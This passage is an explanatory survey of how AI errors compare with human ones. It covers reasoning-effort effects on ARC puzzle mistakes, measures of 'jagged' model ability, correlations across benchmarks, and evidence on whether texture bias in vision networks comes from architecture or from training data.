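When set to higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B made mistakes that involved less simplification, fit more of the examples and were easier to classify. Its weights were the same at every setting, so neither architecture nor training can explain the change. On every measure except shortening, people's mistakes fell between those the model made at medium and high effort.

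The errors that remain at high effort come from harder puzzles, which could distort the comparison. LeGris and colleagues therefore repeated it on the 56 puzzles that people and every configuration had sometimes gotten wrong. The extra shortening still fell, from 29.3 points at low effort to 18.6 at high effort.

At high effort, about 36% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong responses were unfinished or contained no usable grid, compared with 2% at low effort. The table leaves these out because the procedure can't analyze them, so it makes the model's failures look more orderly than they are.

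LeGris and colleagues think the pattern reflects limits on how far both people and models search for a rule. This is plausible but, as with belief bias, similar errors are only weak evidence that people and models work the same way.

Evidence about the order of the examples is less clear. On the 56 shared puzzles, people favored rules that fit the first examples, but among the models only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort clearly did the same. On the full set of puzzles, it did so at all three effort levels, while Qwen3.5-27B showed almost no preference.

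### Different slips on different puzzles

The programs for machine errors added an arithmetic operation, such as doubling a number, in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people. Human errors more often involved skipping a single drawing or recoloring step (about 12%, compared with 2% to 9% for the models).

LeGris and colleagues tested whether such differences can show if a human or a machine made an error. They trained classifiers on counts of the operations that each program added or removed. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rate a random machine error as more machinelike than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5.

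| Configuration compared with people | Range across three classifiers |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium effort | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58–0.61 |

The classifiers did not reliably beat guessing for the two stronger configurations. Those configurations' errors may be more humanlike, but the classifiers also had much less data to learn from, with 197 errors from Qwen3.5-27B compared with 991 from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Counting operations is also a crude way to describe a program, so a better description might still separate these errors from human ones.

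People and models differed more clearly in which puzzles were hard for them. Across the 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between human success rates and those of each configuration was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between configurations. This measure compares how often each group solved a puzzle, while error consistency compares two observers item by item. Some agreement between configurations is unsurprising because three of the four are the same model, but even the lowest correlation between configurations was higher than any between a configuration and people.

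LeGris and colleagues suggest that people and models may favor different kinds of rule. The interface could also explain some of the mismatch. People saw colored grids and answered on a screen, while the models received rows of digits in a text prompt. A person might notice at a glance that a colored pattern is symmetrical, but a model has to find the symmetry by comparing digits in different rows. The digits might also encourage the extra arithmetic. Researchers could test this by giving people the puzzles as digits, or by giving the colored grids to models that take images, and checking whether the same puzzles were then hard for both.

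## Uneven ability across tasks

People and models differ in which grid puzzles they find hard, and they differ in the same way across whole tasks. A model may solve competition mathematics problems but fail at something most adults find easy. Researchers call this uneven profile jagged. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that the unevenness has a pattern, with different models tending to be strong and weak in the same areas.

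### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for perception, which people find effortless. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues see a similar unevenness in GPT-3, which in 2020 did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

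The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks, and some of them could use GPT-4. About half the consultants worked on ideas for new products, a task that suited GPT-4. In that group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results.

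The other half worked on a business problem the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Among consultants without AI, 84% got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. Answers from the consultants with GPT-4 still scored higher for coherence, so a wrong answer could easily have been mistaken for a good one.

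Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI can do well and tasks that it can't, even when both seem equally hard to people. They tested only one task outside the frontier and chose it because it was outside, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The experiment also measured the performance of people working with a model, some of whom may have trusted the model too much.

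In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe the models' own abilities. His example was a model that could solve complex math problems but ranked 9.11 above 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term's history. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultant experiment, replied to Karpathy within minutes and pointed to the earlier paper. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

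### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. They first express the model's score on each task in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

Values above 3 count as 3 and values below −3 count as −3, so that one extreme score can't dominate the result. Jaggedness, J, is the standard deviation of these values over N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

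J = √(sum of (z − z̄)² / N)

A model has a J of 0 if it is better than people by the same amount at everything, or worse by the same amount at everything. Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two tests, the AIME (an American mathematics competition) and ARC-AGI-1.

| | AIME 2025 score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8%) | | |
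| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, J is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics, so its J is lower.

Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and it proves very little about either model. If Gemini 3 Pro took a third test and had a z of −3, its J would rise from 0.91 to 2.19. J also depends on each test's maximum score. The AIME has 15 questions, so z can't exceed 2.50 on this test, and it can't exceed 1.57 on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47 and count as slightly jagged.

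The two human groups also differ. People who take the AIME have already done well in earlier competitions, whereas the puzzle scores come from ordinary online participants. Compared with average adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their J to about 2.0 and 1.3.

Even the average person is better at some tasks than others, but the formula treats the average human profile as smooth by definition. Morris and colleagues accept that this makes jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric" concept. If models supplied the mean and standard deviation instead, people would look jagged. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the norm, a typical adult would score above it on visual puzzles and far below it on competition mathematics. A high J therefore shows that a system differs from people, but not that its abilities are disorganized or defective.

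*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares models with people on 13 cognitive functions. The best model outscored all three human groups on nine of them. Scores across the functions had an average range of 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for the human groups. The true difference is probably smaller, because averaging over a group evens out its members' strengths and weaknesses, while each model was counted separately.

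### Where people expect difficulty

Unevenness would cause less trouble if people could predict where a model will fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether models fail on the questions people expect to be hard. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and transforming information, such as rearranging a schedule. They also asked people how likely a person was to fail at examples of each task, and used the answers to rate every question's difficulty from 0 to 100.

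Within each task, the models generally made more errors as the questions became harder for people, but they made some errors at almost every level of difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. A model might add two 50-digit numbers correctly but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", even though it could answer when the same sum was written as "3913 + 92 =". After allowing for guessing, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions in any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions.

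Newer and more heavily trained models also declined fewer questions. They gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided, and they were not much more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and many of the anagrams were the only questions on which both the models and the checkers rarely made errors.

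All these models date from 2020 to 2023, and none was a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning techniques and external tools might change the pattern. For example, performance on simple sums is a poor guide to the abilities of a model that can run code.

People also form expectations by generalizing from one answer to another. Someone who sees a colleague solve a college physics problem will assume that the colleague can do elementary arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of people doing this with language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections.

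For most random pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimates. When people did revise them, they did so in consistent ways that a small language model could learn to predict. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their estimates.

These generalizations sometimes failed badly. After seeing Llama 2 70B answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy, people became more confident that it could tell which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games, but it could not. It also tracked the players' positions in one soccer problem but lost track in another with almost the same wording.

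A model can become less useful by gaining an ability. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is right wherever the first is, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with easier ones and end up with more wrong answers than a user of the first model.

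To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. If a person gives probability b to a right answer, the score before normalization is:

- b if the model is right
- α × (1 − b) if the model is wrong

A larger α penalizes misplaced trust more heavily. With α = 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.569. With α = 99, for someone who needs 99% confidence, it had the worst, at 0.379. But the best score there was only 0.392, and each comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the exact ranking at high stakes is not very reliable. The expectations also came from a statistical model of the participants, who had seen one earlier answer, while a regular user would see many more.

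*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people in experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux projected human ideas of difficulty onto language models, which helps to explain these mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that human difficulty does predict errors, but they compared questions within a task, where a longer sum is harder for almost any system. People's expectations are more likely to be wrong when they generalize from one task to another, for example when they infer practical moral judgment from a model's knowledge of Hume.

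Organizations can make a similar mistake with test scores. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organization's most common tasks are ones the system handles badly. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of summaries and 30% of schedules. On a test with nine summaries for every schedule, its error rate is 4.8%. In an office where 60% of the tasks are schedules and the rest are summaries, its error rate is 18.8%. An organization that knew the error rate for each kind of task could have calculated this gap in advance.

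### Scores that rise and fall together

Despite this unevenness, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research organization Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Researchers often summarize such data with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If K standardized benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, its share of the variation is:

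share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four benchmarks have a correlation of 0.90 with one another, the first principal component accounts for 92.5% of the variance in scores, compared with 25% if they are uncorrelated. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, and psychologists call the common factor behind it g, for general intelligence.

The shares for language models are often higher. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 79.4% for the economic benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, using a related method that models only the variation the benchmarks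 share.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A sample that included both toddlers and adults would make human abilities look more unified for the same reason. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so their scores could rise together without a single underlying ability.

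The common factor may have weakened recently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer interprets this as a sign of specialization but considers the result provisional. The later group contained only four models, and scores on some tests were nearing the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate.

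A strong common factor might seem to rule out jaggedness, but the two are compatible. These invented scores show why:

| | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% |
| Model B | 75% | 20% |
| Model C | 90% | 30% |
| Average person | 50% | 95% |

Across the three models, scores on the mathematics and clock-reading tests have a correlation of 1, so a single component accounts for all of the variation. Yet every model is much better than people at mathematics and much worse at reading clocks. The correlation shows whether models that beat other models on one test also beat them on the other. Jaggedness compares a model's profile of abilities with the human one, so a weakness that all the models share can add to it without changing the correlation.

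Real models show a similar pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems and reports profiles with broadly the same shape but different overall levels. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning how to achieve a goal and tracking objects that are out of sight were among the weakest.

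The common factor also doesn't measure how humanlike a model is. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. The main dimension of the scores closely tracked model size, but larger models' results were not consistently closer to people's.

### Scattered or patterned errors

These data also test Schneier and Sanders's claim that machine errors are scattered at random across topics. If that were true, how hard humans find an item wouldn't predict errors within a task, and different systems wouldn't be weak in the same abilities.

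*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different families got nearly all of the questions right but gave identical wrong answers to the hardest ones. The errors were mostly on questions that required reasoning about probability or involved changing scientific knowledge. The models may have learned the same misleading associations from overlapping data, but their answers alone can't establish this.

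Errors that follow small changes in wording also cluster, though they look more random. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed on ten slightly different versions of an instruction. For instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

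If each model had the same independent chance of failure on every attempt, GPT-5 would succeed on all ten versions about 66% of the time (0.96^10), and Qwen3-32B about 16%. Both did much better, so their failures must have been concentrated on certain instructions. Qwen3-32B was still unreliable enough that one success was weak evidence that it would succeed on the next version.

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested made mistakes on questions people find easy, as Schneier and Sanders had said models do. These errors may seem random to a user who expects a human pattern, even when another model would make the same ones. Hou and colleagues' results also support the claim that models show little sign of doubt. In most of the models they tested, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than it did in people. When the models could bet on their answers, most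 placed the same bet every time, including some that answered accurately.

### Gaps in training or missing faculties

Models' abilities may be uneven because developers can train them most effectively on tasks where software can check the answers. A program can verify a sum or run code, but it can't easily tell whether advice was tactful. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase jaggedness by pushing models toward specific goals. They haven't tested this idea, which would require measuring J before and after the training.

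Developers also choose which abilities to train. After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component in its benchmark data. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that involve operating a computer but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It links the component to Anthropic's focus on programming, although the component was only borderline statistically significant.

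Zhou and colleagues suggest similar causes for errors on easy questions. Larger training collections may contain more difficult material, which could crowd out simple examples, and later training has often penalized answers that sound unsure.

In *The Yale Review*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that language models' inconsistency arises from the limits of networks trained to mimic language, which, unlike people, don't have bodies, seek out information or care about the consequences of their actions. In her view, jaggedness shows that if these systems have an internal model of the world, it is unlike ours. *AwarenessBench* offers some support for the idea that models lack a faculty, since it found them markedly weaker at metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, than at social awareness. But it also suggests a more ordinary cause, that training data contain little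 about the model itself.

Mitchell adds that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of AI. If the claim is about benchmark scores, it is hard to reconcile with a median correlation of 0.73. It is more plausible for individual questions, because a benchmark score averages over many questions and can hide a failure like the one in the second soccer problem.

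Epoch AI views the limits differently. It contrasts a "deep" explanation of the common factor, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many unrelated abilities. It suggests that Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, but doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can include in training. On this account, a weak spot in the profile is something developers haven't yet worked to improve, and the profile could become more even without AI systems gaining a new kind of ability.

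Gemini went from below the human average on ARC-AGI-1 to above it in one generation, and models later improved on harder versions of the test. Both results fit this account. Mitchell could reply that developers fix the weaknesses that researchers measure and leave other weaknesses in place. Morris and colleagues expect models' abilities to remain uneven, but say a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

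Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they can't have practiced, then checking whether generally more capable models score higher. If they did, models would have an ability that extends beyond their training. But outsiders rarely know what a model has practiced, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Tests that strong models fail also attract more attention, as the car-wash question did, so the best-known examples are likely to make ability look less general than it is.

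## Architecture or training diet

People and AI systems have different structures and learn from different material. Either difference could explain why a model miscounts a dog's legs or loses a game of Go it was winning. The dispute over whether jagged ability comes from missing faculties or from gaps in training is one version of this question. Researchers have studied the question most carefully with a much older error, in which networks recognize objects by their surface, whereas people use shape.

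### The case for each

The argument for architecture is that training can't teach a system an operation that its architecture can't perform. For example, no amount of extra text would let a standard language model finish a very long count in its fixed number of layers. Architecture also affects which solution a system finds first when several would fit its training data. A convolutional network starts by combining neighboring pixels, so it may learn to rely on small patches before it learns anything about the whole object. The human visual system has feedback connections and movable eyes, so it could learn something quite different from the same pictures. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky grew up with sign language but never acquired its grammar, which suggests that a humanlike upbringing isn't enough without a suitable brain.

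The argument for diet is that machines learn to see and speak from material that no person has learned from. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in a thousand categories. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, so a network has to use texture to tell them apart. Most photographs in such collections also show well-lit scenes, while people see things in all kinds of light. On this view, any learner with the same diet would make the same mistakes, and a network trained on what a child sees and hears would avoid them.

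The other candidates are the training objective, which may contribute to the reversal curse, and the interface, which causes many spelling errors.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers can change one of the four factors, hold the others fixed and see whether the error goes away. If new training pictures remove an error, the architecture can't have made it unavoidable, though a new architecture might also have removed it with the original pictures. If the error remains, a different set of pictures might still have worked.

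### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software to combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) had correctly classified all of the original objects and textures separately. Ten people saw 1,280 of the combined pictures, each for a fraction of a second, and chose from 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

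The standard score is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture:

shape choices = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape choices |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained on restyled photographs | 81% |

For the last row, the researchers redid every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survived, but the texture no longer indicated the label. They made the test pictures with a different restyling method, so the result doesn't depend on a single technique. The architecture, objective and interface stayed the same, but the network went from classifying mostly by texture to classifying mostly by shape. In a separate test, it also handled every kind of distortion better except blur, although it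 had seen none of them in training.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that ImageNet causes the preference for texture. Their experiment shows that a convolutional network can learn to rely on shape when it is trained on restyled photographs. But these photographs are also unlike what a child sees, so the experiment leaves open whether more natural changes to the training images would have the same effect.

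### One change at a time

Hermann and colleagues first checked whether shape is harder for these networks to learn. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small ones. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples. Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning an overall shape.

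They then changed how software prepares ordinary photographs for training, a step called data augmentation. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece that small may contain plenty of fur and no outline. In this table, each row adds one change to the row above, always with ResNet-50:

| Training | Shape choices | Accuracy on ImageNet |
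|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With distorted colors | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| With blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| With random noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With pieces of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| With three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The score rose both because the network named the shape more often (in 38.3% of all the test pictures, up from 11.7%) and because it named the texture less often (23.3%, down from 48.4%). The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests that standard training favors texture because texture helps predict the labels in ImageNet.

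Changing the objective had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained to judge how far each picture had been rotated made 32.3% shape choices, compared with 21.9% for one trained on ordinary labels. A network trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches it to match differently altered copies of the same picture, reached 37.0%. The alterations probably mattered more than the objective, because a network trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%.

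The effects of architecture were also small. When attention replaced every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50, shape choices fell from 23.2% to 20.2%. This attention covered only a small neighborhood around each point, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the network could relate distant parts of a picture directly. Three networks modeled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, no better as a group than the others. Architecture made some difference, since AlexNet chose shape more often than ResNet-50 when both learned from ordinary labels (29.8% against 21.9%).

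Even the best of these networks was far below the 96% that people reach. Someone who favors architecture could say that training diet explains the first forty points and brain structure explains the rest.

### An infant's view of the world

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) closed most of the remaining gap by changing the diet again. Newborns have blurry vision, see colors weakly and miss low-contrast patterns. The researchers collected measurements of how these aspects of vision change from birth to age 25, then wrote software that makes training pictures look roughly as they would to a person of each age. In one version, each pass through the pictures counted as two months of life.

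For color, the software mixes a gray copy of the picture with the original:

picture at a given age = (1 − S) × gray copy + S × color original

S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood, so at S = 0.25 the picture is three-quarters gray. For sharpness, the software applies a blur that weakens with age. For contrast, it splits the picture into coarse and fine wave patterns and deletes those too faint for a person of that age to see. All tests used sharp, full-color pictures.

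A ResNet-50 trained only on sharp pictures chose shape 34% of the time. With the infant diet, it chose shape between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on the settings. The version that chose shape 70% of the time was also slightly more accurate at ordinary recognition than the original network (65.0% against 63.0%), while a version that chose it 83% of the time was about four points less accurate than the original. Children aged four to six choose shape about 88% of the time. Shape choices also rose substantially in all eight of the other architectures tested, including transformers, and in networks that learned without labels.

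In a control experiment, a network chose shape less often when it was trained on the same kinds of degraded picture with the ages shuffled into random order. The contrast part of the diet alone raised shape choices to 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone and 85% for the full diet. Earlier studies had mostly focused on blur.

The infant diet also reduced some other nonhuman errors. Under a strong adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a similar diet that adds smooth change over time. It reports that networks trained this way on videos of objects, without labels, were also more resistant to image corruption.

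Some evidence suggests that early experience matters for people too. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that some children born with cataracts have lasting trouble recognizing how the parts of an image fit together, even after the cataracts are removed. They think this is probably because the children missed part of the normal development of vision. But a cataract takes away much more than the blurry stage, so this research doesn't show that missing that stage causes the trouble. Similarly, the experiment on networks shows that this diet is enough to produce a preference for shape in a network, but it doesn't show that people acquire theirs in the same way.

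Another test suggests that a network can choose shape over texture without seeing shape as people do. Its pictures hide an abstract shape in the layout of a natural scene, and people spot the shape easily. A network trained on restyled photographs, which had scored high on the elephant-skinned cats, recognized only 14.3% of the hidden shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 8.7%, and the best network with the infant diet recognized 36.2%. GPT-4o recognized 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, though both are now old models. Retraining on restyled photographs had changed the network's answers about the elephant-skinned cats but given it little of the ability that test was supposed to measure.

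### Doubts about the shape test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the original error was about texture. They object that the "texture" in the combined pictures often includes colors and pieces of outline, and that it fills the background as well as the object. They also note that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

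Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of setting two cues against each other. To disrupt local shape, for example, they cut a picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them. Twenty people took the same test and answered by choosing words instead of icons.

A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when researchers smoothed away the texture in images, so it couldn't have relied on texture alone. It kept only 28% when they disrupted local shape, compared with 76% for people. This suggests that the network depends too much on local shape.

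This changes the description of the error but supports the same kind of explanation. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled squares. But training diet and method can't explain everything, because some other architectures still depended heavily on local shape after modern training.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same 80% as one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second is far better at recognizing both. People also disagreed a lot about which textures the original pictures showed. The researchers therefore made clearer pictures, each showing mainly a shape or mainly a texture, and scored networks on how highly they ranked the right label among all possible labels. On a scale where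 0.5 means no preference, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original pictures and 0.49 on the new ones.

These two figures don't necessarily conflict. The original test measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while the new one measures how well it can use each cue alone. A network could recognize shapes and textures equally well separately and still classify by texture when the two disagree.

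The original pictures also gave Kim and colleagues opposite results depending on what they varied. Higher ImageNet accuracy went with a stronger texture preference among networks that shared an architecture but differed in training, and with a stronger shape preference among networks that had similar training but different architectures. The researchers see this as a fault in the test, and with their own pictures, a stronger shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. But the opposite results could both be real. Augmentation may make a network use shape more and texture less, as it did for Hermann and colleagues, while a better architecture may extract more shape without losing anything. Mixing architectures and training methods in one study could produce either result, or neither.

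*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) compared 86 trained networks and found that texture preference and accuracy don't fully explain how well a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

### Errors on distorted photographs

All of these tests use pictures that researchers designed to test for a particular error. Error consistency lets researchers compare mistakes on a wider range of pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 31 networks with people on photographs with reduced contrast, blur, added noise or other distortions.

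It's hard to know how much blur is equivalent to how much noise, so the researchers ranked the distortions by how much trouble they gave people. They converted each accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and calculated:

difficulty score = (average for distorted pictures − average for clear pictures) / standard deviation for clear pictures

For clear pictures, the converted accuracies averaged 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowered human accuracy to 70%, the converted value would be 0.85 and the score (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. The pictures fell into four groups by score, from clear ones to ones so degraded that people could only guess. The researchers left the last group out of the comparison with networks because errors made by guessing give no information about how people see.

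They combined error consistency with a measure of how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With low contrast, people agreed strongly about which pictures were too hard but not about what they showed. The researchers then divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement between people:

relative agreement = network–human agreement / human–human agreement

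Vision-language models were the most consistently humanlike. With moderate distortion, convolutional networks were about as close to people as vision-language models, and both were closer than transformers. With severe distortion, transformers were about as close as vision-language models, while convolutional networks fell behind, and their error consistency with people was close to zero under severe blur or noise. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

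The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, and none was a 2026 chat model. Only four people saw each kind of distortion at each strength. The results for severe distortion also need some caution because the method matches conditions only by human accuracy, so low error consistency may partly reflect a gap in accuracy.

The change of order between convolutional networks and transformers looks like an effect of architecture, especially since all of the convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet. Versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder also matched people better under moderate than severe distortion, even though their training data and objective were different. That is some of the better evidence here that architecture affects errors. But Xu and colleagues compared existing networks instead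 of training new ones under equal conditions, and they say it is unclear how much of the resemblance within families comes from training.

It is also unclear why the vision-language models did best. They differ from the other networks in their training images, their use of captions and their training objective, and any of these could be responsible. Even a network that predicted human errors perfectly might not explain them. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish prediction from explanation in discussing models of vision, because a network with millions of connections can predict behavior well and still be almost as hard to understand as the behavior itself.

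### Errors that models share

Different AI systems often fail on the same problems, as they did on the ARC grid puzzles and the medical genetics questions. Adversarial images made to fool one network also fool others, even when the networks were trained on separate halves of the data.

Shared errors don't show whether architecture or training diet is at fault, because both explanations predict them. Most leading language models are transformers that learned to predict tokens from overlapping collections of text. If two such models make the same mistake, the likelihood ratio between architecture and diet is close to 1, and it stays there if ten more models of the same kind make that mistake. Part of the agreement may not come from either cause, because some questions are misleading or have a wrong answer in the key, and very different systems would get these wrong too.

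Shared errors are evidence about their cause when the systems have only their architecture or only their training diet in common. If transformers trained on unrelated texts made the same mistakes, and other architectures trained on those texts didn't, that would be evidence that the architecture causes them. If different architectures made the same mistakes only when trained on the same texts, that would be evidence that the diet does. Two halves of one image collection don't count as different diets, since they contain the same kinds of picture with the same kinds of label.

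### Can the two be separated?

A deeper objection is that architecture and diet don't have separate effects to measure, because the architecture determines what a system learns from its diet. Data from Geirhos and colleagues show the problem. They trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can examine only small patches of a picture and can't relate distant parts to each other. The table gives the share of pictures for which the right label was among a network's top five guesses. Each network was tested on the kind of picture it had trained on.

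| | Ordinary photographs | Restyled photographs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 13.9 points |
| BagNet, patches 33 pixels wide | 86.4% | 48.9% | 37.5 points |
| BagNet, patches 9 pixels wide | 70.0% | 10.0% | 60.0 points |

Changing the training diet lowered one network's accuracy by 14 points and another's by 60. The difference between the first and last architectures was 23 points on one diet and 69 on the other. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, no fixed share of the BagNet's failure comes from its architecture, just as no fixed share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. ResNet-50 learned to use shape from the restyled photographs only because it could already combine information from across the picture.

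The same factor can also belong to the training diet in one system and to the architecture in another. In the experiment with the infant diet, blur is part of the training data because software adds it to the pictures. In a real infant, the blur comes from an immature eye and brain, so it is part of the architecture. People also choose where to look, so their bodies partly determine their training diet.

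These points rule out dividing an error into percentages, but the test is still useful. Training ResNet-50 on different pictures was enough to change its preference for texture, and anyone who wants to fix that network can use this fact. The claim has to name the system and the change. "Texture preference comes from diet" is too general, because it would be false of a network that could never process more than nine pixels at once.

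### The cases compared

The table applies the test to errors from this and earlier sections. Where several things changed at once, the last column leaves the question open. Diet and interface come up more often than architecture, but partly because they are easier to change. Adding commas to a number takes seconds, while testing a new architecture properly means retraining a large model from scratch.

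| Error | Change that removed or reduced it | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing texture over shape | Restyled or infant-like training pictures | Diet |
| Mislabeling adversarial images | Adversarial images in training (reduced) | Diet |
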